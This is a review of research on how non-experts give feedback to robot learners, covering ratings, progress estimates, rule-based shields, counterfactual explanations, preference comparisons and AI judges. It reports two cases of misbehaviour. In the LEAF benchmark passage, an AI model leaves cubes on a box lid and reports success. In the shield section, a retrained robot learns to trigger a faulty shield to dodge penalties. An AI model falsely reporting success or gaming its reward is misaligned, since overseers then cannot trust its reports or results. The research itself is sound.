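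With any method of this kind, people can still misjudge the robot, because V depends on what the robot actually does and they can only estimate that by watching. Someone who overestimates the robot's ability will judge it against too high a standard. Wang and colleagues saw more needless corrections with their more successful arm, which suggests that such expectations affect judgements of real robots too.

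### Scores and yes-or-no answers

A score out of ten can convey more than a thumbs-up, but only if the person uses the scale consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, tested this with 90 online workers who were not selected for technical background. Half rated a robot arm's movements as good or bad, and half scored them from 0 to 10. Each person watched 200 three-second clips of the arm trying to press a green button. Participants were not told that the second hundred clips repeated the first.

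People gave the same yes-or-no answer both times for 76.3% of the clips. Scores matched exactly for only 25.2%, but were within one point for 58.2% and within two for 77.7%. Even someone answering at random would repeat a yes-or-no answer half the time and land within two points of an earlier score about 40% of the time.

Judgements also drifted within a session of about half an hour. Between the first and second hundred clips, 74 of the 90 people changed their average rating by more than roughly a tenth, although the robot did exactly the same things in both. Forty-eight became more generous and 26 became stricter. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who gave yes-or-no answers. The experiment cannot separate possible causes such as tiredness, practice and changing expectations. The continuous ratings that Ji and Chen reanalysed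 in 2025 were similarly unstable.

People differed from one another even more. A strict rater may give a 6 as high praise, while a generous one may mean it as a complaint. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote a filter, STEADY, that interprets each score according to how that person usually scores. It splits the first 20 scores at their average into a high and a low group. It then adds each later score to whichever group keeps the two furthest apart, and treats it as good if it joins the high group and bad if it joins the low one. It also weights each score by where it lies within its group.

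The researchers then used TAMER to train a separate robot model on each person's feedback, and ran each model ten times on the real arm. On a scale from −50 to 14, models trained on filtered scores averaged 4.2 points more than those trained on yes-or-no answers and 5.1 more than those trained on raw scores. Models trained by counting every score above 5 as good did about 5 points worse than those trained on filtered scores. The lay workers' scores contained useful information about the robot's movements, but taking the scores literally lost most of it. The button task was simple, and the researchers did not study drift over days or weeks.

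### Progress as an easier question

A score leaves people to decide what they are scoring. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), Yu, Fang and colleagues asked for something more specific, the percentage of the task that the robot had completed. They first showed recordings of a robot making tea to 36 online participants. Half estimated progress at regular points, and the others gave a score from 0 to 100. Their average answers at the end of each recording were very different:

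| What happened | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything went well | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Robot dropped the cup onto the table but finished the task | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Robot failed to pick up the stirrer and went on without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Robot went back for the stirrer and finished | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| Robot dropped the cup at the start and failed | 23.4 | 91.0 |

The failed attempt got a score of 91 apparently because the people giving scores were rating the robot's later movements, which had gone well. People who were asked about progress recognised the failure. In a separate test on simpler tasks, 20 online participants estimated progress and another 20 gave scores, with no significant difference in workload or time between the two groups.

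They then set up a robot arm in the atrium of a university building and recruited 40 passers-by, turning away anyone familiar with robots. Each person used a game controller to make the arm pick up a topping and pour it over ice cream, then watched a replay that stopped ten times so they could estimate progress and give a score. Progress estimates varied much less between people than scores did, with an average standard deviation of 11.6 compared with 25.5. The final estimate was below 90% for every failed attempt and averaged 98.8% for successful ones.

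This is good evidence that people without robotics experience can tell whether a simple task is finished, though they were judging attempts they had just steered themselves. Yu and colleagues did not train a robot on the estimates. Progress scores also leave out some things that matter to users. For example, a robot that slams the cup down on its way to finishing still gets a nearly perfect score.

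### How robot errors change the feedback

The kind of feedback people choose to give can be informative. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues showed 62 online participants six videos of a robot arm preparing a salad. In two, the arm added an ingredient correctly. In the others, it added dishwasher pods, poured from an empty cup, failed to close its gripper on the tomatoes or spilled onion beside the bowl. Thirty-two participants could choose between giving a good-or-bad rating and giving an instruction such as "move to left" or "close gripper". The other 30 typed whatever they liked. Everyone also marked the part of the video their feedback referred to.

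Robot errors led people to mark shorter segments and give more detail. People who could choose between rating and instructing tended to rate the successful runs and give instructions for the faulty ones, and they spent longer on the faulty ones. People who typed their feedback wrote more about errors but took no longer over them. A learning system with only a good-or-bad button therefore leaves people unable to give instructions when they most want to.

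The error with the dishwasher pods was an exception. Participants rated it the most serious of the four, yet they used the plain "bad" rating for it more often than for the others. One participant explained that the robot was missing a concept, which would be hard to teach through a series of movements. Software that treated simpler feedback as a sign of a simpler problem would have gotten this case wrong.

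Typed comments sometimes included encouragement, as rewards had in Sophie's Kitchen. After the robot failed to grasp the tomatoes, one participant wrote "you'll get it next time". A program that counted this as approval would reinforce the failed movement. Huang and colleagues used recordings and did not train a robot, so they could not measure such effects. They found that many comments stated only what had gone wrong, such as onions landing outside the bowl, and suggest that a robot could then ask for an explanation and a way to recover.

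## Finding the cause of a failure and proposing a repair

To avoid repeating a failure, a robot needs to know why it failed or what it should have done instead. Van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, tested whether people with little programming experience can provide this information.

### Three failures in a simulated kitchen

A simulated robot had learned to make a salad, bake a cake and deliver coffee. It then failed at all three in kitchens where something had changed. Twenty-eight online workers explained each failure and wrote a rule to prevent it:

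| Task | What had changed | Repair that works | Explained the failure | Wrote a correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | The tomato slices were gone | Fetch a whole tomato and chop it | 79% | 71% |
| Cake | The wheat flour was gone | Use the almond flour | 71% | 61% |
| Coffee | There was carpet on the floor, and the robot got stuck on it | Never move onto carpet | 82% | 61% |

The workers rated their programming experience at 1.9 on average, where 1 meant none and 2 meant beginner. Nine had interacted with a robot, such as a vacuum cleaner, and one had worked with assembly-line robots. For each task, they saw a picture of the kitchen, a list of the steps taken so far and a message naming the action that had failed. After reading sample rules about opening closed doors and staying within Wi-Fi range, they answered in their own words. Two of the researchers marked the answers and agreed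 on 94% of the explanations and 98% of the rules.

Seventeen people explained all three failures correctly, and two explained none. In every task, fewer people wrote a correct rule than explained the failure, and the gap was widest for the coffee. Seeing that a carpet has stopped the robot is easier than writing an instruction that will keep it off carpets in general. (Van Waveren and colleagues report that 67% of the repairs were correct on average, but the three figures in the table average 64%.)

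The participants had a good deal of help. The robot detected its own failure, so they didn't have to notice that something was wrong, and its message narrowed the search for a cause to a single action. The researchers had also chosen failures that people could explain with everyday knowledge. In an earlier trial with 18 people, a still picture did not make the coffee failure clear, so the researchers added an animation of the robot getting stuck. Unlike some other experiments, this one had no comparison group of roboticists, so we don't know whether roboticists would have done better.

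After writing each rule in words, participants rebuilt it with Blockly, a Google tool for making programs out of visual blocks. Even people whose written rules were correct struggled with this, so the difficulty was in expressing the rules with blocks. In *Leveraging Non-Experts and Formal Methods to Automatically Correct Robot Failures* (2022), van Waveren describes an earlier online experiment in which people used blocks with more success. After one minute of instruction, they could generally build simple rules, such as one that makes a cat go away if it blocks the robot's path, but the work felt harder as the rules required more blocks.

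### From a rule to a shield

A written rule has no effect until someone converts it into a form the robot's software can apply. Van Waveren and colleagues used a shield, which is software that checks each action the policy proposes before the robot carries it out. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) explains that a shield blocks or overrides unsafe actions, and that a classical shield allows all safe ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the idea to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. Before the kitchen experiment, engineers had used shields mainly to enforce safety, not to repair failed policies.

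Let δ(s, a) be the situation that results from taking action a in situation s, and let D be the set of situations that are not failures. A shield that replaces actions follows this rule:

- If δ(s, a) is in D, carry out a.
- Otherwise, carry out c(s, a), the replacement suggested by the person.

In the salad task, the policy proposes "fetch tomato slice". If there are no slices, that action leads to a failure, so the shield substitutes "fetch tomato, chop tomato". Otherwise, the robot fetches a slice as before. The cake shield is similar but replaces only the object, changing "fetch wheat flour" to "fetch almond flour" when the kitchen has no wheat flour.

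The coffee shield removes actions instead of replacing them. In each situation, the robot may choose only from

A_allowed(s) = {a ∈ A : δ(s, a) ∈ D}

where A is the set of all its actions. A step onto the carpet is never in the allowed set, so the robot has to find another route.

Because the rest of the old plan may no longer be the best one, the researchers retrained the robot with the shield in place. They used Q-learning, the method from Sophie's Kitchen, with a small cost for every step and a reward for a correct delivery. The shields came from correct answers by participants, which the researchers coded by hand:

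- **Salad:** Retraining took about 30% less time with the shield than without it.
- **Cake:** The robot learned the task after 104 attempts on average. Without the shield, it had not learned it reliably after 500.
- **Coffee:** The robot learned the task after 24 attempts on average, but never learned it without the shield. When the researchers added a penalty for stepping on carpet, it could learn without a shield but needed 25% more attempts.

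The coffee result is the most interesting of the three because a lay person's sentence about carpets worked better than a penalty, and choosing a suitable penalty requires an understanding of reinforcement learning. However, the conditions favoured the shield. The robot took random actions only about a tenth of the time during retraining, which made it hard to discover a new solution without help.

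The simulated kitchen was also completely predictable, so the result of every action was known in advance. Real robots slip and misjudge distances. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an example of an agent on slippery ground near lava. Its designers have to choose how much risk the shield allows, which determines how far the agent stays from the lava. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that, once chance is involved, no shield can be safe and also block as few actions as possible. "Never move onto carpet" doesn't specify how long a detour the robot should take to lower the risk of ending up on carpet, so someone else would have to decide.

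### What wrong rules did

Van Waveren and colleagues also built a shield from one wrong answer for each task. In the salad task, the wrong rule was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. There were no slices, so the second step failed and triggered the same rule again, in an endless loop. The wrong cake rule, which ended with fetching wheat flour, also caused an endless loop.

Retraining did not fix the salad loop. The software counted the whole correction as one step and then ended the attempt, so the robot received a smaller penalty for triggering the faulty shield than for searching for a solution, and it learned to trigger the shield. The researchers prevented this by adding a large penalty for the correction, which again required expert knowledge.

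The wrong coffee rule was harder to detect. It made the robot move one tile down, one to the right and one up. This put the robot back on the carpet, which triggered the same three moves again and took it to the delivery point. The rule fitted only that floor plan, and in a larger kitchen the same moves might take the robot further from its goal. But this robot learned fastest and earned the highest reward of all the coffee robots, so anyone who judged the rules by reward would have picked the wrong one.

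Van Waveren and colleagues suggest that people who see a single failure may write a rule that fits only that case. They propose testing each rule in a range of settings before relying on it. Endless loops are easier to catch, because software can count how many times in a row a shield has activated.

### Filtering the answers

A robot that asks strangers for help needs a way to discard bad advice. The researchers tested whether correct answers resemble each other. They turned each answer into a list of word counts and measured the similarity of two lists, x and y, as

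similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The similarity score is 0 when two answers share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. For answers to the same task, the average similarity was 0.60 to 0.65 among correct answers and 0.27 to 0.43 between correct and incorrect ones. A clustering program then grouped similar answers.

The groups of correct answers contained 52 of the 55 correct rules but also 11 of the 29 wrong ones. Keeping only the rules in these groups would raise the share of correct rules from 65% to 83%, leaving about one in six wrong. But the researchers knew which answers were correct, whereas a robot would have to guess which groups to trust. Counting words also ignores their order, so "Use almond flour instead of wheat flour" and "use wheat flour instead of almond flour" have a similarity of exactly 1.

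Another filter could reject rules that call for actions the robot doesn't have. Only one wrong answer per task used available actions, so this check would have removed most of them. It would not have removed the three that the researchers turned into faulty shields, and it could also reject a sensible suggestion for an action the robot ought to learn.

Van Waveren and colleagues also suggest majority voting. Suppose five people answer independently and each has a 65% chance of being right. The probability that at least three are right is

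10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76

With eleven people, it rises to about 85%. The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when everyone sees the same picture and reads the same message. An unclear picture of a carpet can mislead all five. In the coffee task, several people made the same kind of mistake by copying parts of the instructions as their answer.

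Voting also reduces accuracy when most people are wrong. If each person has only a 40% chance of explaining a puzzling failure, a majority of five will be right about 32% of the time. But if the wrong answers differ, they split the vote, so the correct answer may win with less than half of it. To count the votes, the software would have to recognise that "fetch almond flour" and "use an alternative flour" can mean the same thing.

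### Showing a scene in which the robot would have succeeded

People could see and recognise the causes of the kitchen failures, but a robot that learns to act from camera images can fail for stranger reasons. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot trained only with ceramic and metal mugs that crashes into the coffee table when asked to fetch a glass one. The owner might blame the table or the mug's position, but the robot fails because the mug is made of glass.

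In a pilot study, five people looked at a simulated robot arm's tasks and selected the features they thought mattered, without any explanation from the software. None did better than chance. Two selected too many features because they couldn't tell what would affect the robot. The other three selected too few. When the task was to put an object on "the blue pan", for example, they chose the colour but forgot the shape, because they didn't imagine a scene with a blue object that wasn't a pan. Asking more people would not have helped much.

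Peng and colleagues therefore make the diagnosis easier with a counterfactual explanation, which shows how the situation would have had to differ for the robot to succeed. The method has five steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and the person says whether it failed.
2. The person demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
3. Software edits features of the scene, such as colours and shapes, until it finds the smallest change that makes the robot's existing policy act as the person did.
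4. The person sees the successful run in the altered scene and says whether the difference should matter for the task.
5. If it should not, the software makes copies of the demonstration in which that feature takes other values, and retrains the robot on them.

In step 3, the software minimises the number of changed features, subject to

|aₜᶜᶠ − aₜʰ| < ε at every time step t

where aₜᶜᶠ is the robot's action in the altered scene, aₜʰ is the person's action in the demonstration and ε is a small tolerance. For the mug, changing glass to ceramic would be enough.

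The answer in step 4 depends on what the person wants. Someone who wants the robot to fetch any mug will say the material doesn't matter, and the robot can then practise with every material, but someone who thinks of the glass object as a cup will say it does matter. Even a roboticist who knew exactly why the robot had failed would still have to ask the person. In *How to Talk Robot*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Peng says the method means people don't have to explain exactly what the problem is.

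For the main experiment, Peng and colleagues recruited 20 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About a quarter had a technical background, and a tenth had worked with machine learning. Each person handled 12 failures, giving 240 responses in all. The failures came from two simple navigation games and a simulated arm that moved objects on a table. The arm's environment was the most complicated, with 29 shapes and 81 colours.

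People identified the changed feature much more accurately when they saw the altered scene (p < 0.001 in all three settings), and the benefit was greatest with the arm. Part of this benefit may come from considering the problem a second time. Peng and colleagues call their design a comparison between separate groups, but they describe showing people the failure first and the altered scene afterwards.

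The participants also kept their goal in mind. If the task was to go to the blue object, for instance, the software might show that the robot would have succeeded with a red one. People rejected changes that mattered to the task, like this one, 79% of the time, and accepted irrelevant changes significantly more often. A robot that retrained on the remaining 21% would learn to ignore something its user cared about.

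More accurate diagnoses led to better robots after retraining. However, no robot was retrained on an individual participant's answers. This part of the experiment used the participants' average accuracy to set how often the software varied the right feature. The demonstrations came from a program that had been given the desired behaviour, not from the participants. In a home, the owner would have to provide a demonstration, and a poor one could lead the search to the wrong feature.

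To search for the cause, the software needs a list of features that might matter and a way to edit each of them in an image. If the robot failed because of a reflection and nobody listed reflections, the explanation will miss the cause. People also cannot give a mixed answer, such as saying that blue and green are fine but red is not.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce a similar explanation from what the agent itself has learned. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. The researchers trained a second model to predict in the reverse direction. Given the desired action and its result, it generates a picture of what the agent would have expected to see beforehand.

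Seventy online participants watched a game character fail to make coffee from ingredients that included lava. The researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object in each scene. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw what the character had expected at each of those moments. To explain the failure, they chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

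| What the researchers changed | Correct with expected scenes | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

People who saw the expected scenes also reported less mental effort and more trust than those who didn't, and took about as long to answer. The case of the unneeded object shows why diagnosis is so hard without help. The agent failed when the object was missing because it had always trained with it in place, but a person who knows the recipe has no reason to suspect an object that isn't in it.

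Singh and colleagues deliberately trained an inflexible agent that would fail when its surroundings changed. They also made sure that one of the four snapshots showed the moment it went wrong, whereas a person at home would have to find that moment themselves. They suggest that people could use such explanations to rearrange a room so that the robot succeeds, but they did not test this.

Counterfactual explanations may not suit every situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) compared them with plain statements of the cause in a 17-person study of smart homes. Participants preferred the counterfactual version when they wanted to fix a problem, and the plain cause when they were short of time or wanted simpler language.

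### Explanations in words

A sentence can be enough if it contains the right information. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed online participants a simulated robot failing to move objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Some causes were visible, such as an object being out of reach. Others were internal, such as a fault in the software that controls movement. Participants tried to identify the cause and a solution, first without help and then with one of four kinds of explanation or none:

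| Explanation | Example when an object is hidden |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and reason | It could not find the object because something was hiding it |
| Failed action and previous step | It finished scanning but could not find the object |
| All three | It finished scanning but could not find the object because something was hiding it |

The full explanation worked best overall. For internal faults, people who received it improved significantly more than people given no explanation, both at finding the cause (p = 0.0018) and at choosing a solution (p = 0.044). For visible faults, it significantly improved only their ability to find the cause. The kitchen robot used by van Waveren and colleagues gave people the failed action and the steps before it, but people had to find the reason for the failure themselves.

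The results do not measure how well lay people diagnose failures unaided, because Das and colleagues excluded 10 of the 80 people they recruited for identifying everything correctly in the first round. They assumed that these people could not be novices, but some may have been lay people who were good at diagnosing failures.

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the full explanations from the robot's internal data. In an office it had not encountered, different versions of the network gave the right explanation 82% of the time on average. The best version helped people about as much as explanations written by hand, but the experiment's 41 participants, split into three groups, were too few to rule out a moderate difference.

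An explanation also has to use terms the listener can connect to something in the room. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, using a browser game in which people made repairs in response to written requests for help. They called participants "experts" if they saw extra information, such as labels on robot parts, and "novices" if they did not, regardless of training. Of the participants who reported a field, 65% worked or studied in computing, engineering or robotics.

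For the same 321 requests, experts succeeded 76.9% of the time and novices 60.1%. The difference was greatest when people had to match invented names such as "Vornak" to parts. Novices did better when the request also described the part's colour or shape. When AI language models wrote the requests, the gap was similar, with experts succeeding 73.9% of the time and novices 57.5%. Someone who knows what needs repairing can therefore still fail because they can't tell which part the robot means.

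### Robots that diagnose themselves

Das and colleagues could tell people the reason for each failure because they had defined the possible causes in advance. With today's learned policies, the cause may be hidden in a neural network. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) give the example of a gripper that closes just short of a bowl. The policy may have misjudged where the bowl was or closed the gripper too early, and the two failures look identical to lay and expert observers alike.

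The MIND method breaks the network's activity down into separate features and links some of them to recognisable events, such as "gripper near bowl" and "about to close gripper". If "about to close gripper" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, MIND reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. The researchers tested MIND in simulation and on a real robot, but did not study whether lay people could use its reports.

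*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes an assistive robot that explains its failures in words and suggests repairs. In tests, it correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of its errors about the state of the world, and 78% of its suggested repairs were right. A vision-language model without access to the robot's internal information did considerably worse. The researchers have yet to test whether users find the explanations helpful.

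Some robots can now work out a repair themselves once someone tells them the cause of a failure. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose AI models control a simulated arm in 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap. In one task, the arm had to put cubes into a box covered by a transparent lid. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 left the cubes on the lid and reported success.

The researchers then gave the models hints after failures caused by misjudged shapes or physical properties. Revealing the hidden cause raised the recovery rate from 43% to 93% for Opus 5.5 and from 29% to 71% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was most of the improvement gained by telling them the repair. Without a hint, the models often attributed the failure to a slip in the movement and adjusted the speed or force.

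In the kitchen experiment, people had to find the cause of the failure and also write a rule that would work. On failures that were hard to see, telling Opus 5.5 to check every part of the goal raised its success rate from 0% to 13%, while telling it the cause raised it to 88%. A remark such as "there's a lid on the box" could therefore be enough for a robot like this, and would help much more than advice to be more careful. The benchmark supplied these hints, however, and a lay helper would first have to notice the lid.

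## Choosing the better of two robot videos

People who can't explain why a robot failed may still see which of two attempts went better, and preference comparisons require only that judgement. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) recommends comparisons for tasks that people find hard to demonstrate or to judge one action at a time.

### How choices become a reward

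People's choices train the reward model, which gives a number to each moment of a video. Adding up these numbers gives a total for each video, R_A and R_B. Most methods assume that a person prefers video A with the probability

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If the two videos' totals are equal, the probability of choosing video A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's total is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The model therefore allows for mistakes and changes of mind, which are more likely when the totals are close.

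Training adjusts the reward model's totals to fit people's choices. Suppose the model gives a total of 3 to a run in which the coffee robot goes round the laptop and 4 to a shorter run over the keyboard. It predicts that a person will choose the detour 27% of the time. If the person does choose it, the software raises the detour's total and lowers the other one, in proportion to the error, 1 − 0.27 = 0.73. Had the detour already been ahead by 2, the error would have been 0.12 and the same choice would have changed the totals little. Meanwhile, the robot practises to earn a higher total, which produces new videos to compare.

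A comparison depends only on the difference between the two runs' totals, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. Comparisons therefore can't show whether either run was good enough.

Pooling several people's answers can also hide their preferences. If half want the arm to move quickly and half want it to move slowly, their choices split evenly and the model gives speed no weight, although everyone cares about it.

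### The backflip and the hired raters

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, used this method to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Raters compared clips one or two seconds long. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

Christiano and colleagues also wrote a reward for backflips by hand. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes it as a formula that gives a higher reward for more backflips in a given time. Writing it requires knowing which of the robot's measurements amount to a backflip, whereas a rater only has to recognise one.

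For other tasks, the researchers hired contractors who did not understand the algorithm. The contractors read one or two sentences about each task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs, usually taking three to five seconds over each. These tasks had a known reward, so a program could label the pairs perfectly by always choosing the clip with the higher reward. The researchers trained some agents on the contractors' choices and others on the program's.

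In the simulated robot tasks, the contractors' labels ranged from about half as efficient as the synthetic ones to equally efficient. A four-legged robot called Ant learned better from the contractors' labels than from synthetic ones, apparently because the researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the Atari games, the contractors' labels often worked about as well as a synthetic set 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace, which left some parts of a game with too few labels.

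This is fairly strong evidence that people who don't know the algorithm can give useful comparisons, because it measures what the agents learned. But the contractors were compared with a program, so we don't know how roboticists would have done in their place. The synthetic labels were also perfect only according to a reward that someone had written, and people sometimes taught the agents things that the reward left out, as the Pac-Man volunteers did.

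People also had to label only a small share of an agent's actions, as little as 1% according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, and the reward model scored the rest. But if raters consistently favour the wrong thing, the reward model applies their mistake to everything the robot does.

### Comparisons that only guide exploration

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne et al., 2023) limits the harm from mistaken comparisons by using them only to guide the robot's exploration. Its method, HuGE (Human-Guided Exploration), starts with an already specified goal, such as a particular arrangement of blocks. People see two situations that the robot has reached and say which is closer to the goal. The robot then returns to the situations that look most promising and explores from there.

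The robot learns how to act from its own experience rather than from using these answers as a reward. It treats each situation it reached as if that had been the goal and copies the actions that led there. For example, pushing a block to the left of the table is a failure if the block belonged on a shelf, but the robot can still use the attempt as a correct example of how to push a block to the left.

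Wrong answers therefore send the robot to explore in unhelpful places, and it may take much longer to find the shelf, but they don't teach it that the block belongs on the left of the table. With Christiano's method, the same wrong answers would change the reward, and therefore what the robot was trying to achieve.

For the crowdsourcing trial, Torne and colleagues collected answers from 109 people in 13 countries, who had no particular expertise and answered whenever it suited them. They report that the method could learn from this noisy feedback. In six simulated tasks, it outperformed the earlier methods they tested, some of which never solved the task, and did nearly as well as a version with perfect guidance. They also trained a real LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm, directly from camera images.

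The way HuGE protects against wrong answers also limits the tasks it suits. It needs a goal that can be described as a final situation, so it suits "put the bowl on the shelf" better than "carry the bowl gently". To teach a robot to be gentle, people have to judge how it moves, and the robot has to learn from their judgements.

### Agreement on success and agreement on quality

Whether comparisons can teach such things depends partly on whether people see the same differences. Robotics researchers now collect thousands of human judgements of robot videos, mostly to find the best policy. Their figures on how often raters agree are useful here, though the raters were rarely lay people.

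People agree most about whether a robot completed its task. In *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an annotator "with relevant experience" judged 6,500 simulated attempts at household actions such as closing a fridge or placing a mug under a coffee machine. The annotator followed fixed rules and saw the instruction, the starting scene and the final moments from several cameras. A second annotator judged 1,000 of the attempts and gave the same answer for 95.4% of them. Since 58% of all the attempts had succeeded, two people who each guessed "success" 58% of the time would have agreed on about half.

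Doing a task well involves more than completing it, and *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements of both. The evaluators were roboticists and people helping them at seven universities, who watched a real arm in their own laboratories. For each comparison, an evaluator chose a task and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. The evaluator gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, then chose the better one and explained why.

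In 11% of comparisons, an evaluator's preference did not match their own progress scores. The evaluator either preferred one policy after scoring both equally, or preferred the policy they had scored lower. This figure doesn't measure disagreement between people. In their written explanations, evaluators described differences that the scores had not captured. In one comparison, both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but one dropped it too early and had to pick it up again. In another, both put down a cup, but then one arm went back to its starting position while the other kept grabbing at the cup.

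Atreya and colleagues used 612 comparisons to rank seven policies. The results of a much larger test, in which evaluators scored every policy on every task, were closer to this ranking than to the results of a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The researchers had to extend the Bradley-Terry model because it assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. When a task is very easy or very hard, both policies succeed or both fail, which hides the difference between them. The extended model estimates task difficulty as well as policy strength, using only the evaluators' preferences.

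People agreed less about quality than about completion. In *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently compared 200 pairs of videos, with both videos in a pair showing the same task in the same setting. They chose the same video in 88% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The description of the test includes no information about whether they had any training in robotics. If every pair had a right answer and the two annotators made mistakes independently, each would have been right about 94% of the time, but raters' mistakes aren't always independent.

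The researchers compared the annotators' choices with a quality score from 0 to 5. A completed task starts at 5 points, and an incomplete one starts at 4 times the fraction of steps achieved. The score then loses points for problems along the way:

| Problem | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Minor harm, such as a light collision | 0.5 |
| Severe harm | 2 |
| One or two retries | 0.5 |
| Three or more retries | 1 |
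| A failure from which the robot could not recover by itself | 1 |

The score agreed with the annotators' choices 80% of the time on average. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and found that the annotators had sometimes overlooked a brief retry or a harmful event. An interface with separate questions about drops, collisions and retries might catch details that people miss when they only choose a favourite.

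But people also notice such events and decide that they don't matter much. Navasardyan and colleagues applied their score to comparisons from RoboArena. Where the evaluators had called two successful runs equally good, the score matched their judgement in only 35% of cases, mostly because it deducted points for retries and minor harm. A simple measure of progress matched it in 83%. When one run had succeeded and the other had failed, the score matched the evaluators' judgement 91% of the time. The remaining disagreements were about what counts as success, for instance whether a robot that lifts an object and then drops it has done the job.

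Quality ratings can be consistent if raters share a detailed standard. *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) had ten people it describes as experts rate real robot runs from 1 to 10, based on task completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. Each expert's ratings put the runs in nearly the same order as the average of the other nine, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

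Two features of the study raise that figure. The experts knew whether each run had succeeded, which gave them a common starting point, and the average of nine people's ratings is steadier than any one colleague's. Knowing the outcome can't explain all of the agreement, though, because success or failure alone correlated at only 0.53 with the experts' average ratings.

These percentages and correlations measure different things, and they also depend on the videos. It is easier to choose between a robot that finishes and one that never moves than between two clumsy successes. None of the four studies compared lay raters with roboticists, so the high agreement may not hold for lay people. Ratings also depend heavily on the question and the instructions, as shown by the online workers who gave a failed tea-making attempt 91 out of 100.

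Quality judgements can affect what a robot learns. Navasardyan and colleagues trained policies to put objects in a basket. With the smallest training set, policies caused harm, such as knocking something over, in 47% of runs when trained on randomly chosen examples, 40% when trained only on successful ones and 32% when trained on those with the highest quality scores. With four times as much data, all three rates were between 30% and 33%. The scores came from the simulator's records, not from people, so the study shows that accurate quality judgements can help, but not that human raters would make them.

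### Automated judges compared with people

An automated judge is an AI model that watches a robot's behaviour and scores it in place of a person. Such judges are now close to people on whether a simple task is complete, provided they have a clear standard. Lyu and colleagues tested several against their human labels:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
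| The simulator's own success check | 69.1% | 22.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, judging directly | 86.1% | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Smaller model, conditions from the instruction only | 82.5% | 17.0% | 17.8% |
| Smaller model, starting scene added | 87.9% | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| Smaller model, picture of the goal added (PROVE) | 96.8% | 5.8% | 1.2% |

The simulator did worst, although it had exact information about every object. Its check for the mug covered only whether the mug was near the coffee dispenser and the gripper had moved away, so it accepted a mug lying on its side. The accuracy of ground truth taken from a robot's records therefore depends on how well someone has programmed the check.

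PROVE writes down the conditions for success before it looks at the result. Given only the instruction, the model invented requirements, such as closing a cabinet door that had been open from the start. Adding the starting scene removed many of these. An AI-generated picture of the finished task then made the conditions more precise, for example about how an object should rest on a shelf. When the researchers also gave the model that picture while it judged the result, agreement fell to 90.4%, probably because the picture shows only one of several acceptable outcomes.

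The same procedure raised GPT-6.1 Sol to 96.9%. This is slightly above the 95.4% agreement between the two annotators, but the human figure comes from a smaller sample, so the comparison doesn't establish that the AI judges better than a person. The model's remaining errors mostly involved details that are hard to see in the final frames, such as whether a kettle had switched on or a fridge door had closed completely.

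Lyu and colleagues also trained a faster judge on PROVE's verdicts and used it to reward a robot policy. On 15 simulated tasks, the policy's success rate, as measured by PROVE itself, rose from 50.2% to 56.6%, compared with 52.0% when the reward came from the simulator's own check.

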